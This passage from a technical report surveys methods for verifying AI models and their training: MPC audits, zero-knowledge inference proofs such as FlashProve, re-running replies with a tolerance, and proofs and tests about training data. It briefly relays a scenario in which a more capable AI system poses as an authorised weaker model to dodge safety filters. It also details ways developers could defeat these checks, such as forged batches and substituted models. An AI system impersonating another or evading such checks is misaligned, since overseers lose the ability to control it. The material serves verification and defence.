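Arc, a system by Lycklama and colleagues, lets the developer train normally, commit to the data and the finished model, and use MPC only when someone asks for an audit. The difficulty is showing that the shares the developer supplies for the audit match the earlier commitment. Recomputing a standard hash under MPC is slow because hash functions contain many operations that require communication between the parties.

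Arc instead treats the committed numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial, g(z) = x₁z + x₂z² + x₃z³ and so on:

1. The developer commits to a random number that will mask the result.
2. The parties pick a random point β.
3. Each party uses its shares to calculate its part of g(β) plus the mask. This takes only additions and multiplications by known numbers, so the parties exchange nothing until they reveal the total.
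4. The developer proves that the committed polynomial and mask give the same total.

If the developer supplied different numbers, the two totals would almost certainly differ. In the BERT example, these checks added 11 minutes to the 5.4 days of training. Hashing under MPC would have added 1.1 days, and an older method that commits to each number separately would have added 16 weeks. Arc's audit also identifies a party that stops it from completing, so a developer could not secretly sabotage an audit it expected to fail.

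In an inspection, Arc would tie a hidden test to the committed weights but would not show how the developer produced them. If training takes place outside MPC, Arc requires a zero-knowledge proof of training, which is still impractical for large models. The tested version also uses elliptic-curve commitments rather than the hashes described earlier, so the developer would have to publish both types of commitment and prove that they cover the same weights.

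### Hiding known answers among the questions

Pal and colleagues found a way to check with less computation that the developer ran the agreed model. If a privacy method hides the input from the developer, the inspector can mix in a few tokens for which it knows the correct output. The developer can't tell which tokens these are, so it can't run the agreed model only on them.

The first protocol inserts three test tokens at random positions and prevents them from affecting the rest of the text. The inspector then compares the model's raw output scores for these tokens with stored values. Ordinary rounding differences changed the scores by at most 11 in total, while a single step of fine-tuning on one example changed them by at least 471. But a developer who left out one random token from a 100-token text would avoid all three test tokens 97% of the time.

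The second protocol also adds one of 100 secret disturbances to the rest of the text. A small program then tries to identify the disturbance from the output at each position. A developer that skips a token has at most a 1% chance of guessing its disturbance. Combined with MPC, this protocol took 22 seconds for the first token, compared with 370 seconds for a zero-knowledge proof on the same model.

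The recognition program is right about 99% of the time. If it has to be right at all 100 positions, the inspector would wrongly reject an honest developer about 63% of the time, according to Pal and colleagues' formula. Allowing a few mistakes would fix this but let the developer skip a few tokens. Both protocols also assume that the weights are public and that a trusted party has calculated the stored values. For a secret model, a jointly guarded facility could calculate those values once, but the inspector would still learn more from the raw scores than from a pass or fail.

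### Tasks that are small enough today

Adding up secret totals is easy, so several developers or data centres could check their combined number of operations against a limit. Each would still have to prove that its own figure was true.

A short multiple-choice test is also practical on a model with a few billion weights. At the speed You and colleagues reported, 1,000 questions of 128 tokens each would take about 26 hours on one H100, plus the time to calculate the score. The same test on the example model would need roughly 1,300 H100-hours, which is affordable, but nobody has yet run a model of that size this way. Tests with long answers are impractical because, at 21 minutes per token, one answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 15 days under MPC.

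An inspector could also run a secret classifier on randomly chosen training texts, for example to look for dangerous biology. For 300 texts of 128 tokens (the sample size used earlier) and a classifier the size of BERT-large, *FuseFSS* would need about 15 minutes, 700 gigabytes of traffic and 11 terabytes of one-time keys, if both sides followed the protocol. The developer would also have to show that the texts came from the data it committed to before training.

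## Checking that the model in use is the model that was inspected

The methods so far reach a conclusion about one set of weights, but customers never see those weights. They send text to the developer's servers and get text back, which a different model could have produced. A developer could pass an inspection with the 405-billion-weight model and then sell access to one trained with ten times the computation, or save money by serving a cruder copy. In *FlashProve*, Blanco (2026) relays a scenario from the AI company Anthropic in which a more capable system replaces the authorised one and poses as the weaker model to avoid the safety filters that would otherwise apply. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that outside evaluators also cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one being served.

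A commitment to the final weights can connect the model in use to the model that was inspected. The last link of the training record's hash chain already contains such a commitment. The developer has to publish it, because otherwise the developer could give the inspector one value and customers another. Every later reply from the model then has to be traceable to the published value.

Services often round a model's weights to 8 or 4 bits each (quantisation) before running it, which shrinks the example model from 810 gigabytes to about 405 or 203. The rounded file has a different hash from the original. A checking program could repeat the rounding on the inspected weights, which takes little computation, and confirm that the result matches the file on the servers.

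### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a zero-knowledge proof system for inference, which means running a finished model. The developer encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them. For each reply, the developer records the multiplications, roundings and other operations the model performed, and proves that they used the committed weights and produced that output. A customer uses the commitment, the input and the output to check the proof. The proof hides the weights and all intermediate values, but not the architecture.

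Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a sparse model from Meta with 400 billion weights. In its sparse layers, each token uses one of 128 blocks of weights plus a shared block, so only about 17 billion weights are active per token. FlashProve proves only the active part of the computation and that the model picked the right block, without revealing which one. The weights pass through the chip in pieces, so one H100 with 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory is enough.

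| Measure | Result on one H100 |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
| One proof made alone | 58 seconds |
| 24 proofs made together | 223 seconds, or about 110 tokens a second |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking a proof on an ordinary processor | 17 seconds with 24 threads, 21 seconds with one |
| Chip time compared with ordinary serving | about 70 to 95 times |

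Batches of 64 reached 123 tokens a second, but *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that they were unreliable on chips with 80 gigabytes of memory.

The speed of 110 tokens a second includes prompt tokens. According to 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, each proof in the main test covered a request of 1,024 tokens but checked only the first output token. Checking every token of the reply took no measurable extra time. The speed was about 39 tokens a second if only the checked reply tokens are counted.

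Anthropic measured FlashProve's overhead against vLLM, a common serving program, reading the same requests on eight H100s in an 8-bit format. An overhead of 72 times implies that vLLM handled about 7,900 tokens a second per chip. At 2 FLOP per active weight, that is only 14% of the chip's 8-bit peak, or 18% at the highest load tested, where the overhead was 94 times. NVIDIA's 8-bit training benchmark reached 43%. Against serving software that did as well, the overhead would be about 230 times, so the comparison with vLLM understates it. Sparse models are harder to run efficiently, so the real figure is probably lower than 230. The overhead would also be smaller for a service that mostly writes long replies, because chips read text three to five times faster than they write it, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025).

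Anthropic's model Claude helped build the system. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the main security guarantees in Lean, a proof checker. Two programs check FlashProve's output. One is a fast C++ program for daily use, and the other is a slow Lean program that accepts only statements the security theorem covers. They agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same protocol, so someone still has to compare them by hand. The program that makes the proofs is not formally verified. A bug there should not let a false proof pass, but it could leak the weights, so the developer has more reason to worry about it than the inspector does.

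The limits are tight for real use:

- A request can have at most 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, prompt included.
- The proof covers a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. A service running the usual floating-point version will sometimes choose another token, and then an honest reply has no valid proof.
- The test proved that each checked token had the highest score ("greedy decoding"). Chat services usually draw the next token at random, favouring high scores.
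- FlashProve requires a sparse model, so it could not handle the example model as it stands. If someone adapted it and the work grew with the number of active weights, the speed would fall from 110 tokens a second to fewer than five.

To avoid making customers wait, the developer sends the reply first and proves it later. A customer may therefore act on a tampered reply before the check fails. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes Anthropic calling the work "intermediate progress".

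### Earlier and rival proof systems

In 2024, Sun and colleagues' zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to a 13-billion-weight Llama model and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an extrapolation that a 2,000-token reply would take 23 days for commitments and 18 days for proofs. These estimates look far too pessimistic, because a developer needs to commit only once per model and a single pass can cover all the tokens of a finished reply, as in FlashProve.

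Most later work tries to find better ways to divide or combine the proofs. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) removed the back-and-forth between the prover and the verifier. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) combines proofs recursively and avoids a one-time setup with secret numbers. *NANOZK* (March 2026) proves each layer separately.

Only one earlier system, VerInf, had produced a proof for Llama 4 Maverick. It took 14.3 hours to generate a proof for 1,000 tokens, and the 93.6-gigabyte result took another 17.7 hours to check. VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine much weaker than an H100, which explains part of the difference in proving time but not why VerInf's proof was about 5,000 times as large.

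In August 2026, the startup Attestable announced a system that handles up to 16,000 tokens, far more than FlashProve. It too needs whole numbers for the matrix multiplications. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable ran its benchmarks on a single H100 and labels them alpha results.

### Re-running replies with a tolerance

If a trusted machine can hold the weights, it can check a reply by running the model again, but the results won't always match. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of the same prompt through a 235-billion-weight model gave 80 different replies, even though the software always chose the highest-scoring token. Their method, DiFR, measures how much a reply differs from what the trusted machine would have produced.

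The check relies on how serving software chooses tokens at random. The software adds noise, fixed by a shared seed, to every token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose the model gives "cat" 5.0 and "dog" 4.8, and the noise adds 0.1 and 0.5. The totals are 5.1 and 5.3, so the reply should contain "dog". If it contains "cat", the gap is 0.2, which could be a rounding difference. A gap of 6 would suggest another model. The inspector averages the gaps over many tokens. The developer must not be free to choose the seed, or it could try thousands and keep the reply it likes best.

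More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. On models with 8 to 30 billion weights, the test reliably detected a 4-bit copy within 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's working memory in 8 bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On one sparse model, the standard test did not detect an increase in temperature (the amount of randomness) from 1.0 to 1.1 when the inspector allowed for several kinds of chip. When both sides used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

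A lightly fine-tuned copy should also agree with the original on most tokens, so an inspector would probably need a long sample to tell them apart. Comparing raw scores, as in the protocols with hidden test tokens described earlier, should reveal the difference sooner.

Other methods compare the model's internal values. In TOPLOC, a method by Ong and colleagues, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold missed small changes such as quantisation. With their own variant, Activation-DiFR, which mixes the internal values into a few random combinations, they detected a 4-bit copy from two tokens.

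These records show that the inspected model processed a text, but not that it generated it. A developer hiding a stronger model could have that model generate the reply, run the text through the inspected model, and hand over valid records. Checking the tokens against the seed detects this substitution. A provider trying to save money would gain nothing from the same trick, because it would still have to run the full inspected model.

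All these methods need the weights. For a secret model, the re-running would have to happen in a jointly guarded facility, but a single server could hold the weights.

### Attested serving and tests from outside

An enclave can check the weights as it loads them. The chip's report identifies the software, so it is evidence about the weights only if that software compares their hash with the published commitment and refuses to load weights that don't match. Attested serving works with long texts and random sampling, and with well-tuned software it is only slightly slower.

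Attestation has failed in practice because of ordinary configuration and software errors. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two recent breaches at companies that sell attested inference. One company's server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, the enclave worked, but a flaw in the attested software let an outsider run code inside the enclave. Someone with that access could also replace the model after the start-up measurement. Miller adds that volunteers do most of the auditing of such software, and that several reviews of the same code had missed a serious flaw.

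An inspector with no help from the developer can still compare replies statistically. Karvonen and colleagues describe a test by Gao and colleagues that checks whether replies from the service and from a trusted copy could come from one source. A test by Zhu and colleagues takes one reply to each prompt from the service and typically 100 from the trusted copy, then ranks the service's tokens by how likely they are under the copy. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common. Both tests need access to a trusted copy, and a developer that recognises the test prompts can answer them with the inspected model.

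| Method | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Any checked token that the committed weights would not choose, including from a fine-tuned or quantised copy | Requests over 1,024 tokens; randomly drawn replies |
| DiFR on tokens | A 4-bit copy within about 300 tokens; a wrong seed | Slight changes, if the sample is short |
| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | A different model doing the computation | Text that another model wrote |
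| Attested serving | Unapproved software or weights at start-up | Later changes; reports signed with a stolen key |
| Statistical tests from outside | A different model behind much of the traffic | Rare substitutions; special treatment of test questions |

### A budget for spot checks

Suppose a service sends 10 million replies a day, and a model other than the inspected one generates 1% of them. The developer commits to a log of the day's requests and replies, customers can confirm that theirs are in it, and the replies to check are chosen at random. By the sampling formula given earlier, checking 300 replies, or 0.003% of the traffic, gives a 95% chance of including at least one from the wrong model.

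The inspector also has to recognise a reply that came from the wrong model. If a quantised copy picks the same token as the original 95% of the time, a proof that checks one token per reply detects the copy only 5% of the time, and the inspector needs 6,000 replies. Checking 100 tokens per reply detects it more than 99% of the time, so 300 replies are again enough.

Re-running has a different problem, which is that honest replies sometimes fail too. If the inspector sets the tolerance so that 1% of honest replies fail, a sample of 300 will contain about three failures if the developer is honest and about six if it is cheating. Either developer could easily produce either number by chance. With 1,600 replies, the expected counts are 16 and 32, and the inspector would wrongly accuse an honest developer only about 5% of the time and miss a cheating one about as often.

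| Check | Replies | Share of the day's traffic | H100 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of every reply token | 300 | 0.003% | 48 minutes |
| Proof of one token per reply | 6,000 | 0.06% | 15.5 hours |
| Re-running with a tolerance | 1,600 | 0.016% | 3.5 minutes |

The times are for requests of 1,024 tokens to Llama 4 Maverick, at the speeds Anthropic measured. The example model uses about 24 times as many weights per token, so the first row would rise to about 19 hours and the last to about an hour and a half. A large service could manage either. Even at an overhead of 94 times, a developer could prove one reply in 9,400 for 1% of its serving costs. It seems sensible to re-run a larger sample first and examine only the failures closely, for example with an exact re-run on matching hardware.

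Statistical tests run from outside do much worse here. If a different model produces 1% of the replies, the overall statistics shift by at most one percentage point, and distinguishing that shift from chance could take tens of thousands of queries.

### What counts as the same model

A developer can change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing the committed weights. One way is to add an adapter, such as a LoRA. Another is to use a system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions at the start of each conversation, which can make a model refuse a topic or pursue it. A FlashProve proof applies to an input that the checker knows, so the developer would have to disclose the system prompt or extend the protocol to hide it.

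Many services also route requests among several models. A developer that commits to two models and proves that one of them produced each reply could still send the inspector's questions to the more cautious model, so the proof must also cover the routing rule.

Karvonen and colleagues define the expected behaviour by a full specification of the architecture, weights, number format, sampling settings and seed. But in their tests, one serving program ran with the same settings as another and still differed from it about as much as a deliberately degraded configuration did. They leave the user to decide whether such a difference matters. For the example model, a usable claim might read, "Every reply came from the weights with this hash, rounded to 8 bits by this program, with no adapter, one of these system prompts and this sampling rule."

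A check on replies covers only the replies in the log. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, argues that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres, and that verification tools could let them reopen. Proofs of inference could help by showing that chips were serving an approved model, but they cannot rule out training on other chips. If a developer's staff use an undeclared model in-house, no customer has a copy of their queries. To find that model, the inspector has to go back to accounting for the whole data centre.

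## Testing claims about the training data

An inspector who knows which weights are in use still does not know what data they were trained on. A developer might have to show that it trained on licensed books, that it never used a hospital's patient records, or that almost none of its data was about making pathogens.

### What can be proved and what can only be tested

Suppose the developer committed to a list of its training documents before the run. It could then make four kinds of claim:

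| Claim | How to check it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The run used this dataset | Re-run random steps with the listed documents | The developer skipped some documents in steps that nobody re-ran |
| The run did not use this document | Prove that the document is not on the list | The developer used an altered copy or an unlisted one |
| At most 1% of the data is of a forbidden kind | Run a classifier on the listed documents | The classifier makes mistakes, or the forbidden data is unlisted |
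| The run used nothing else | Account for every change to the weights, starting from random numbers | Unlisted data in a single step makes the claim false |

Proving that a document is missing from the list is fairly simple. If the developer sorts the documents' hashes before committing to them, it can open the two neighbouring entries that the missing hash would fall between. But changing one character gives a document a different hash, so this rules out only exact copies.

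A proof about the list of training data applies to the model only if the list is complete, so most data claims depend on showing that the developer used no other data. That is also the hardest claim to check, because an inspector can only look for traces of documents it already knows about. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, describes how a developer could train on its own scraped data first and the trust's data afterwards, then present only the later part as the whole run. The paper suggests using proof-of-learning to prevent this, but checking every checkpoint that way would amount to repeating the training.

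A complete list of the training data can still omit sources the model learned from indirectly. If another model was trained on the patient records and then wrote some of the training text, the new model may have learned some of the records' contents even though the records are not on the list.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out to verify the whole list. Their protocol has five steps:

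1. The developer hashes every document and computes a seed from all the hashes and a short random number r: seed = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r). The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. The developer holds out the last documents in that order as validation texts, which it must not train on.
2. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals. In the main experiment, on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, this was every 1,000 steps out of 18,000.
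3. The inspector receives the data, code and checkpoints, and recomputes the seed, the starting weights and the order.
4. For each interval, the inspector tests whether the model has just learned from the documents that the record lists there.
5. The inspector re-runs any suspicious intervals, plus a few random ones.

The seed prevents the developer from inventing data to fit a finished model. Changing one bit of one document changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the data, so the developer can't design a document to push the weights in a chosen direction at a particular step.

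Step 4 relies on a model's tendency to do slightly better on text it has just seen. The inspector measures memorisation of a document d by a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = average loss on the validation texts − loss on d

Suppose the validation loss is 3.10 at two successive checkpoints, and a document's loss falls from 3.12 to 3.00. Its memorisation rises by 0.12, from −0.02 to 0.10. Choi and colleagues found that memorisation is highest on average at the first checkpoint after the model trains on a document, and then fades.

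The inspector can use these jumps to check the order of the data. If the documents listed for an interval were unrelated to it, about half would have a jump above the median for the whole dataset. The probability that at least 65 out of 100 would do so by chance is about 0.2%.

The jumps also put an upper limit on the share of listed documents that the developer skipped. Skipped documents should behave like validation texts, so about 10% of them should fall in the bottom tenth of validation jumps. If only 2% of all listed documents fall in that range, the developer skipped at most about 20% of them (2% divided by 10%).

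Testing 1% of the documents this way takes about 1.3% as much computation as the training, not counting any re-runs. For the example model, that would be about 400,000 H100-hours.

Choi and colleagues tried four ways of cheating:

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Join the start of one run to the end of another | The weights jump at the join, and the later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier data |
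| Hide that jump by averaging the two checkpoints in varying proportions | The loss looks smooth, but the invented checkpoints lack the memorisation signal |
| Skip 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in an interval | The memorisation test distinguishes these intervals from honest ones |
| Add 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% computer code, to an interval | The memorisation test shows nothing, but the weights change more than usual and a re-run does not match |

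The last attack, adding data, is the one that matters for the claim that the developer trained on "nothing else". If the developer adds data to most intervals, re-running a few at random should expose it. If it adds a lot to one interval, the change in the weights stands out. But a modest addition to a few intervals escapes both checks, so the protocol cannot detect one copyrighted book or a few documents that plant a backdoor. Choi and colleagues also list other possible ways to cheat: small direct edits to the weights, combinations of attacks, and a false learning rate (how strongly each step changes the weights).

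The protocol does not cover reinforcement learning either, because the model generates much of that data during training and the developer can't hash it beforehand. When data arrives in large batches, the developer can compute a new seed for each batch. The largest model tested had 1 billion weights. The memorisation signal was clearer in that model than in one with 70 million weights, where it became faint towards the end of training.

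There seems to be no published attack on the full set of tests, but this is weak evidence that they are secure, since Choi and colleagues themselves call them heuristic. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) sorts forged records by whether forgers invent the data or manipulate the training algorithm, and whether they do so before or after producing the checkpoints. The seed makes it hard to invent data to fit existing checkpoints, but it protects much less against a manipulated algorithm, such as one with a false learning rate.

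A verifier could use the memorisation tests to quickly screen every interval and choose which ones to re-run, even in a design that requires exact re-runs, like that of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

### Membership tests on a finished model

An outsider who suspects that a developer used its documents usually has no training record, only access to the model. A membership test tries to work out from the model's behaviour whether a given item was in the training data. In an early paper, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to recognise how a model's predictions differ between items it has trained on and items it has not. A simpler test flags a document if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. Two numbers describe how good a test is:

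- true positive rate = P(the test flags the document | the model trained on it)
- false positive rate = P(the test flags the document | the model did not train on it)

Suppose researchers train a model themselves and try a test on 1,000 documents they used and 1,000 they did not. It flags 300 of the first group and 50 of the second, so the true positive rate is 30% and the false positive rate is 5%. A publisher then runs the test on 10,000 articles, of which a developer secretly used 100. If the rates stay the same, the test will flag about 30 of the used articles and 495 of the others, so only about 6% of the flags will be correct. The test will also miss about 70 of the used articles, so a negative result is poor evidence that the developer did not use a document.

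Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that tests often flag items that merely resemble training items. They conclude that a test can identify a group of similar items that the model has memorised, but cannot reliably identify which of them the developer used.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, make a more basic objection, which is that nobody can measure the false positive rate for a commercial model. Measuring it would require training the model repeatedly without the document and counting how often the test flagged it anyway. An outsider does not know the rest of the training data and could not afford the training. Researchers therefore estimate the rate from other documents that the model can't have seen, and Zhang and colleagues find problems with each choice:

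- Articles published after the model's training ended mention new events and topics. The model may find them harder for that reason alone.
- Articles from just before and just after the cutoff date are more alike. But the developer may have collected that source a year earlier, in which case it used neither group. The comparison also doesn't help with older articles.
- Unpublished drafts could be a comparison for the published versions. Maini and colleagues use such held-out texts in a dataset-level test, which combines weak signals from many documents. But a finished article differs from a draft, and publishing it changes what other people write.

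Zhang and colleagues use Harry Potter to illustrate the effect of publication. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability, because its training data included reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about him. A test that compared the two versions would wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the books.

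They propose planting random strings to avoid these problems. A publisher picks one string at random from a large set and hides it in a web page, for example in code that readers don't see. Later it measures the model's loss on every string in the set and ranks them. If the model did not train on the planted string, every position in the ranking is equally likely, so

false positive rate ≤ k / (number of possible strings)

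when the publisher accuses the developer only if the planted string is among the k lowest losses. With 1,000 possible strings and k = 10, the rate is at most 1%. The calculation works for any model, however the developer trained it, provided that the string did not influence anything else in the training data. That is plausible for a meaningless string that nobody reads.

A publisher can also watermark its text by building in a slight statistical preference for certain words. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected a watermark in a model when 5% of its training text carried one. For the example model, 5% would be 780 billion tokens, far more than most publishers own. Zhang and colleagues also accept verbatim extraction as evidence, in which a short prompt makes the model reproduce a long, unusual passage. Failing to extract a passage does not show that the developer left it out of the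 training data.

A hospital could plant random strings in its records now so that an inspector could test future models for them. But it has to plant them before anyone takes the data, and a developer that cleans its text may delete the strings without noticing.

With a training record, the inspector can get a valid comparison for the documents on the list. In Choi and colleagues' protocol, the seed determines which documents the developer holds out, so these should be a random sample of the same collection. The inspector has no such sample for data that the developer left off the list.

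### Different data, same update

A developer that trained on a forbidden document could try to replace that document in its training record afterwards. This is called data forging, and it is possible because a training step depends only on the average of the changes computed from each document in a batch. If two documents would change a weight by 1 and 5, and two others by 2 and 4, the average is 3 in both cases, so the weights after the step do not show which pair the developer used.

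A real forger has to match the average for every weight at once, which is much harder. Large batches make this easier, because the averages of two large random samples from the same source tend to be close. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that, for any tolerance above zero, the probability that one dataset drawn from that source can replace another approaches 1 as the batches grow.

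Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured whether forged batches could pass as hardware noise. They repeated honest training steps on four small models, the largest with 5.7 million weights, and compared the differences between repeats with the errors from forged batches. When the forger replaced a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest difference in 32-bit training and about 100 times in BF16 training. An inspector who had measured the noise carefully would easily catch such a forgery.

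Replacing one document is harder to detect. When one example in a batch of 100 was forged and training used BF16 numbers, the error was sometimes about as large as the noise in honest training. Meta's reported training speed for the example model is also for BF16. If that model's run had 100,000 steps, each batch would contain about 19,000 texts, and one text would contribute about 0.005% of the average. Nobody has tested forging at that scale, but a check that allows small errors seems least reliable for a claim that the run did not use one particular document.

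Choosing the tolerance is also difficult. In one test, an RTX 4090 chip reproduced its own record to within about 10⁻⁸, but its results differed from those of a Tesla V100 by up to 10⁻⁶. An inspector who used the smaller figure would reject an honest record from the other chip, while the larger figure would let a forged record deviate 100 times as far.

Bit-exact checks remove the tolerance. When Suliman and colleagues switched on deterministic calculation and used the same type of chip, honest re-runs matched exactly. A forged batch would then have to give exactly the same result for every weight. Suliman and colleagues cite a proof by Baluta and colleagues that existing forging methods can't do this. New methods might, because in theory many different batches can have the same average. But they conjecture that it is computationally infeasible to find such a batch made of valid data, such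 as images with permitted pixel values.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculate how rare suitable replacements are. For a tolerance ε, the volume of the set of examples that would work is at most proportional to

ε^((d − r)/2)

Here d is the number of values that describe an example, and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing the example hardly affects the update. If d − r is 100, halving the tolerance reduces this limit by a factor of about 10¹⁵, so a random example will almost never work. A forger can search for one that works, but Dixit and colleagues expect it to look unusual enough for a statistical test on the batch to detect. Their theory treats examples as points in a continuous space, so it applies only loosely to text.

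Committing to the data in advance probably matters as much as exact matching, because a forger would then have to choose the replacement data before knowing the weights at that step. Developers who delete data on request do not have this constraint, since they start with a finished run. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a system for proving in zero knowledge that a developer has removed data from a model, therefore includes defences against two known forging methods.

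### Running the tests in private

Choi and colleagues let the inspector see the weights, data and code, but suggest moving the tests to a trusted cluster like the one in Shavit's plan. An enclave could also run the memorisation tests, because these need only the model's weights, and the example model's weights fit on one protected server. Laminator, described earlier, already uses an enclave to attest to simple properties of a dataset.

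Zero-knowledge proofs are another option. ZkAudit, from *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), could prove the result of a test on the committed data. Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT proves a model's loss, which can serve as the score in a membership test, but the test's false positive rate remains unknown.

When a rights-holder has a secret list of its own, the two sides can use private set intersection, which finds the items that two lists have in common. In a simple version, both sides use the same public rule to convert each of their documents into a number h. The rights-holder raises its numbers to a secret power a, and the developer raises its own to a secret power b. They exchange the results, and each applies its own power to what it received. Because (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ, matching documents get the same final number. The calculation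 uses remainders after division by a very large prime, which makes it impractical to work backwards to h.

*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, reports that current protocols can compare two lists of a million items in under six seconds. But the protocols leave no proof that an auditor could check later, and they don't show that the developer entered its real training data.

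Sharma's protocol is for a bank that suspects a company of training a credit-scoring model on stolen customer records. The bank wants to prove this to an auditor without handing over the records. It works as follows:

1. The bank computes a commitment to each of its records, puts them into a tree and publishes the root.
2. Before training, the company publishes two sets of commitments to its own data. One has a commitment for each column (such as age or credit limit), and the other has one for each customer record.
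3. The company trains the model and uses the column commitments to prove in zero knowledge that it carried out every step correctly.
4. For each of the company's record commitments, the bank gives the auditor a proof that the record is in its tree or that it is not.
5. The auditor checks all the proofs and learns which of the company's records came from the bank.

Sharma tested this on data about credit-card customers in Taiwan, with 4,096 records on each side. The share of the company's records that came from the bank varied from 5% to 100%. The auditor identified every copied record and never flagged a clean one. Each proof about a record was around 20 kilobytes and took about 4 to 12 milliseconds to check. Proving a training step took up to 3 seconds for 256 records with 23 columns.

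These tests assumed that the company was honest about its commitments. The protocol does not force the column commitments and the record commitments to describe the same data. A cheating company could therefore train on the stolen records, commit to their columns, and publish record commitments for a clean dataset, and both sets of proofs would pass. Sharma calls closing this gap the highest priority for future work.

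The protocol would have other problems with a language model's training data:

- It finds only exact matches, so a developer could change one character in every document. The two sides would have to agree on how to standardise the text, or compare short passages.
- The record commitments contain no random number, because the bank and the company must get the same result for the same record. Anyone with a copy of a web page could therefore compute its commitment and see whether the developer used that page. This could reveal much of the developer's choice of data (see the next section).
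- It covers only linear and logistic regression and makes the final weights public.

Comparing the lists would be the easier part. Each proof would take 12 milliseconds to check, so checking proofs for the example run's 1.9 billion texts would take about 260 days on one processor thread, or a day on 260 threads. The proofs would take up about 38 terabytes. In a guarded facility, the two sides could instead compare ordinary hashes and release only the number of matches.

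### Bounding the share of forbidden text

Suppose the developer claims that a public classifier would flag at most 1% of its training texts as dangerous biology. After the developer has committed to the texts, a random draw picks n of them, and a checking program runs the classifier on these. If a fraction q of the sample is flagged, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the true fraction p is likely to exceed it:

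P(p ≥ q + t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

For 95% confidence, the right side has to be 0.05, which gives

p ≤ q + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 100,000 texts, the margin is 0.39 percentage points. If the classifier flags 400 of them, or 0.4%, the true share is at most 0.79% and the claim passes. With 10,000 texts, the margin is 1.2 points, so the claim would fail even if the classifier flagged nothing. The size of the corpus does not affect the margin.

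Hoeffding's inequality is simple, but it gives a looser limit than necessary when the share is small. An exact calculation for 400 flags in 100,000 texts gives an upper limit of about 0.43%. If the classifier flags nothing, the sampling formula used earlier requires only 300 texts to show with 95% confidence that the share is below 1%. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 15,000.

So far, p is the share of texts that the classifier would flag, not the share that is actually dangerous. If the classifier flags a fraction T of dangerous texts and a fraction F of harmless ones, the true dangerous share is

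(p − F) / (T − F)

Suppose T is 80%. The inspector can assume that F is zero, which gives the highest possible share. The limit then rises from 0.79% to 0.98%, and the claim just passes. If the classifier catches only half of the dangerous texts, the limit rises to 1.6% and the claim fails. But a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts would flag about 1% of a clean corpus, and an honest developer would fail unless the inspector knew F well enough to subtract it.

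Both error rates have to be measured on texts like those in the corpus, which is hard when the corpus is secret. A dishonest developer can also reword dangerous texts until a public classifier no longer flags them, and T could then be close to zero for those texts. The inspector could keep its classifier secret until the developer has committed to the data, or run it under secure multiparty computation.

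For the example model, even 0.79% of the training data is about 120 billion tokens. If a small amount of dangerous text matters, classifying the whole corpus makes more sense than sampling it. A classifier with 1 billion weights would need about 3 × 10²² operations for 15.6 trillion tokens, by the usual count of 2 FLOP per weight per token. At Meta's training speed, that is roughly 22,000 H100-hours, or 0.07% of the chip-hours that Meta reported for the model. Sampling is more useful when each check takes a lot of computation or labor, for example when it requires a cryptographic proof or a human reader.

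## What the inspector learns anyway

Every inspection method gives the inspector some information beyond whether the claim is true. Scher and colleagues list the risk of leaking sensitive information as one drawback of their draft treaty. Leaks can come from the verdicts, the public parts of a scheme, the physical traces of a computation, and the people and equipment on site.

### Counting bits

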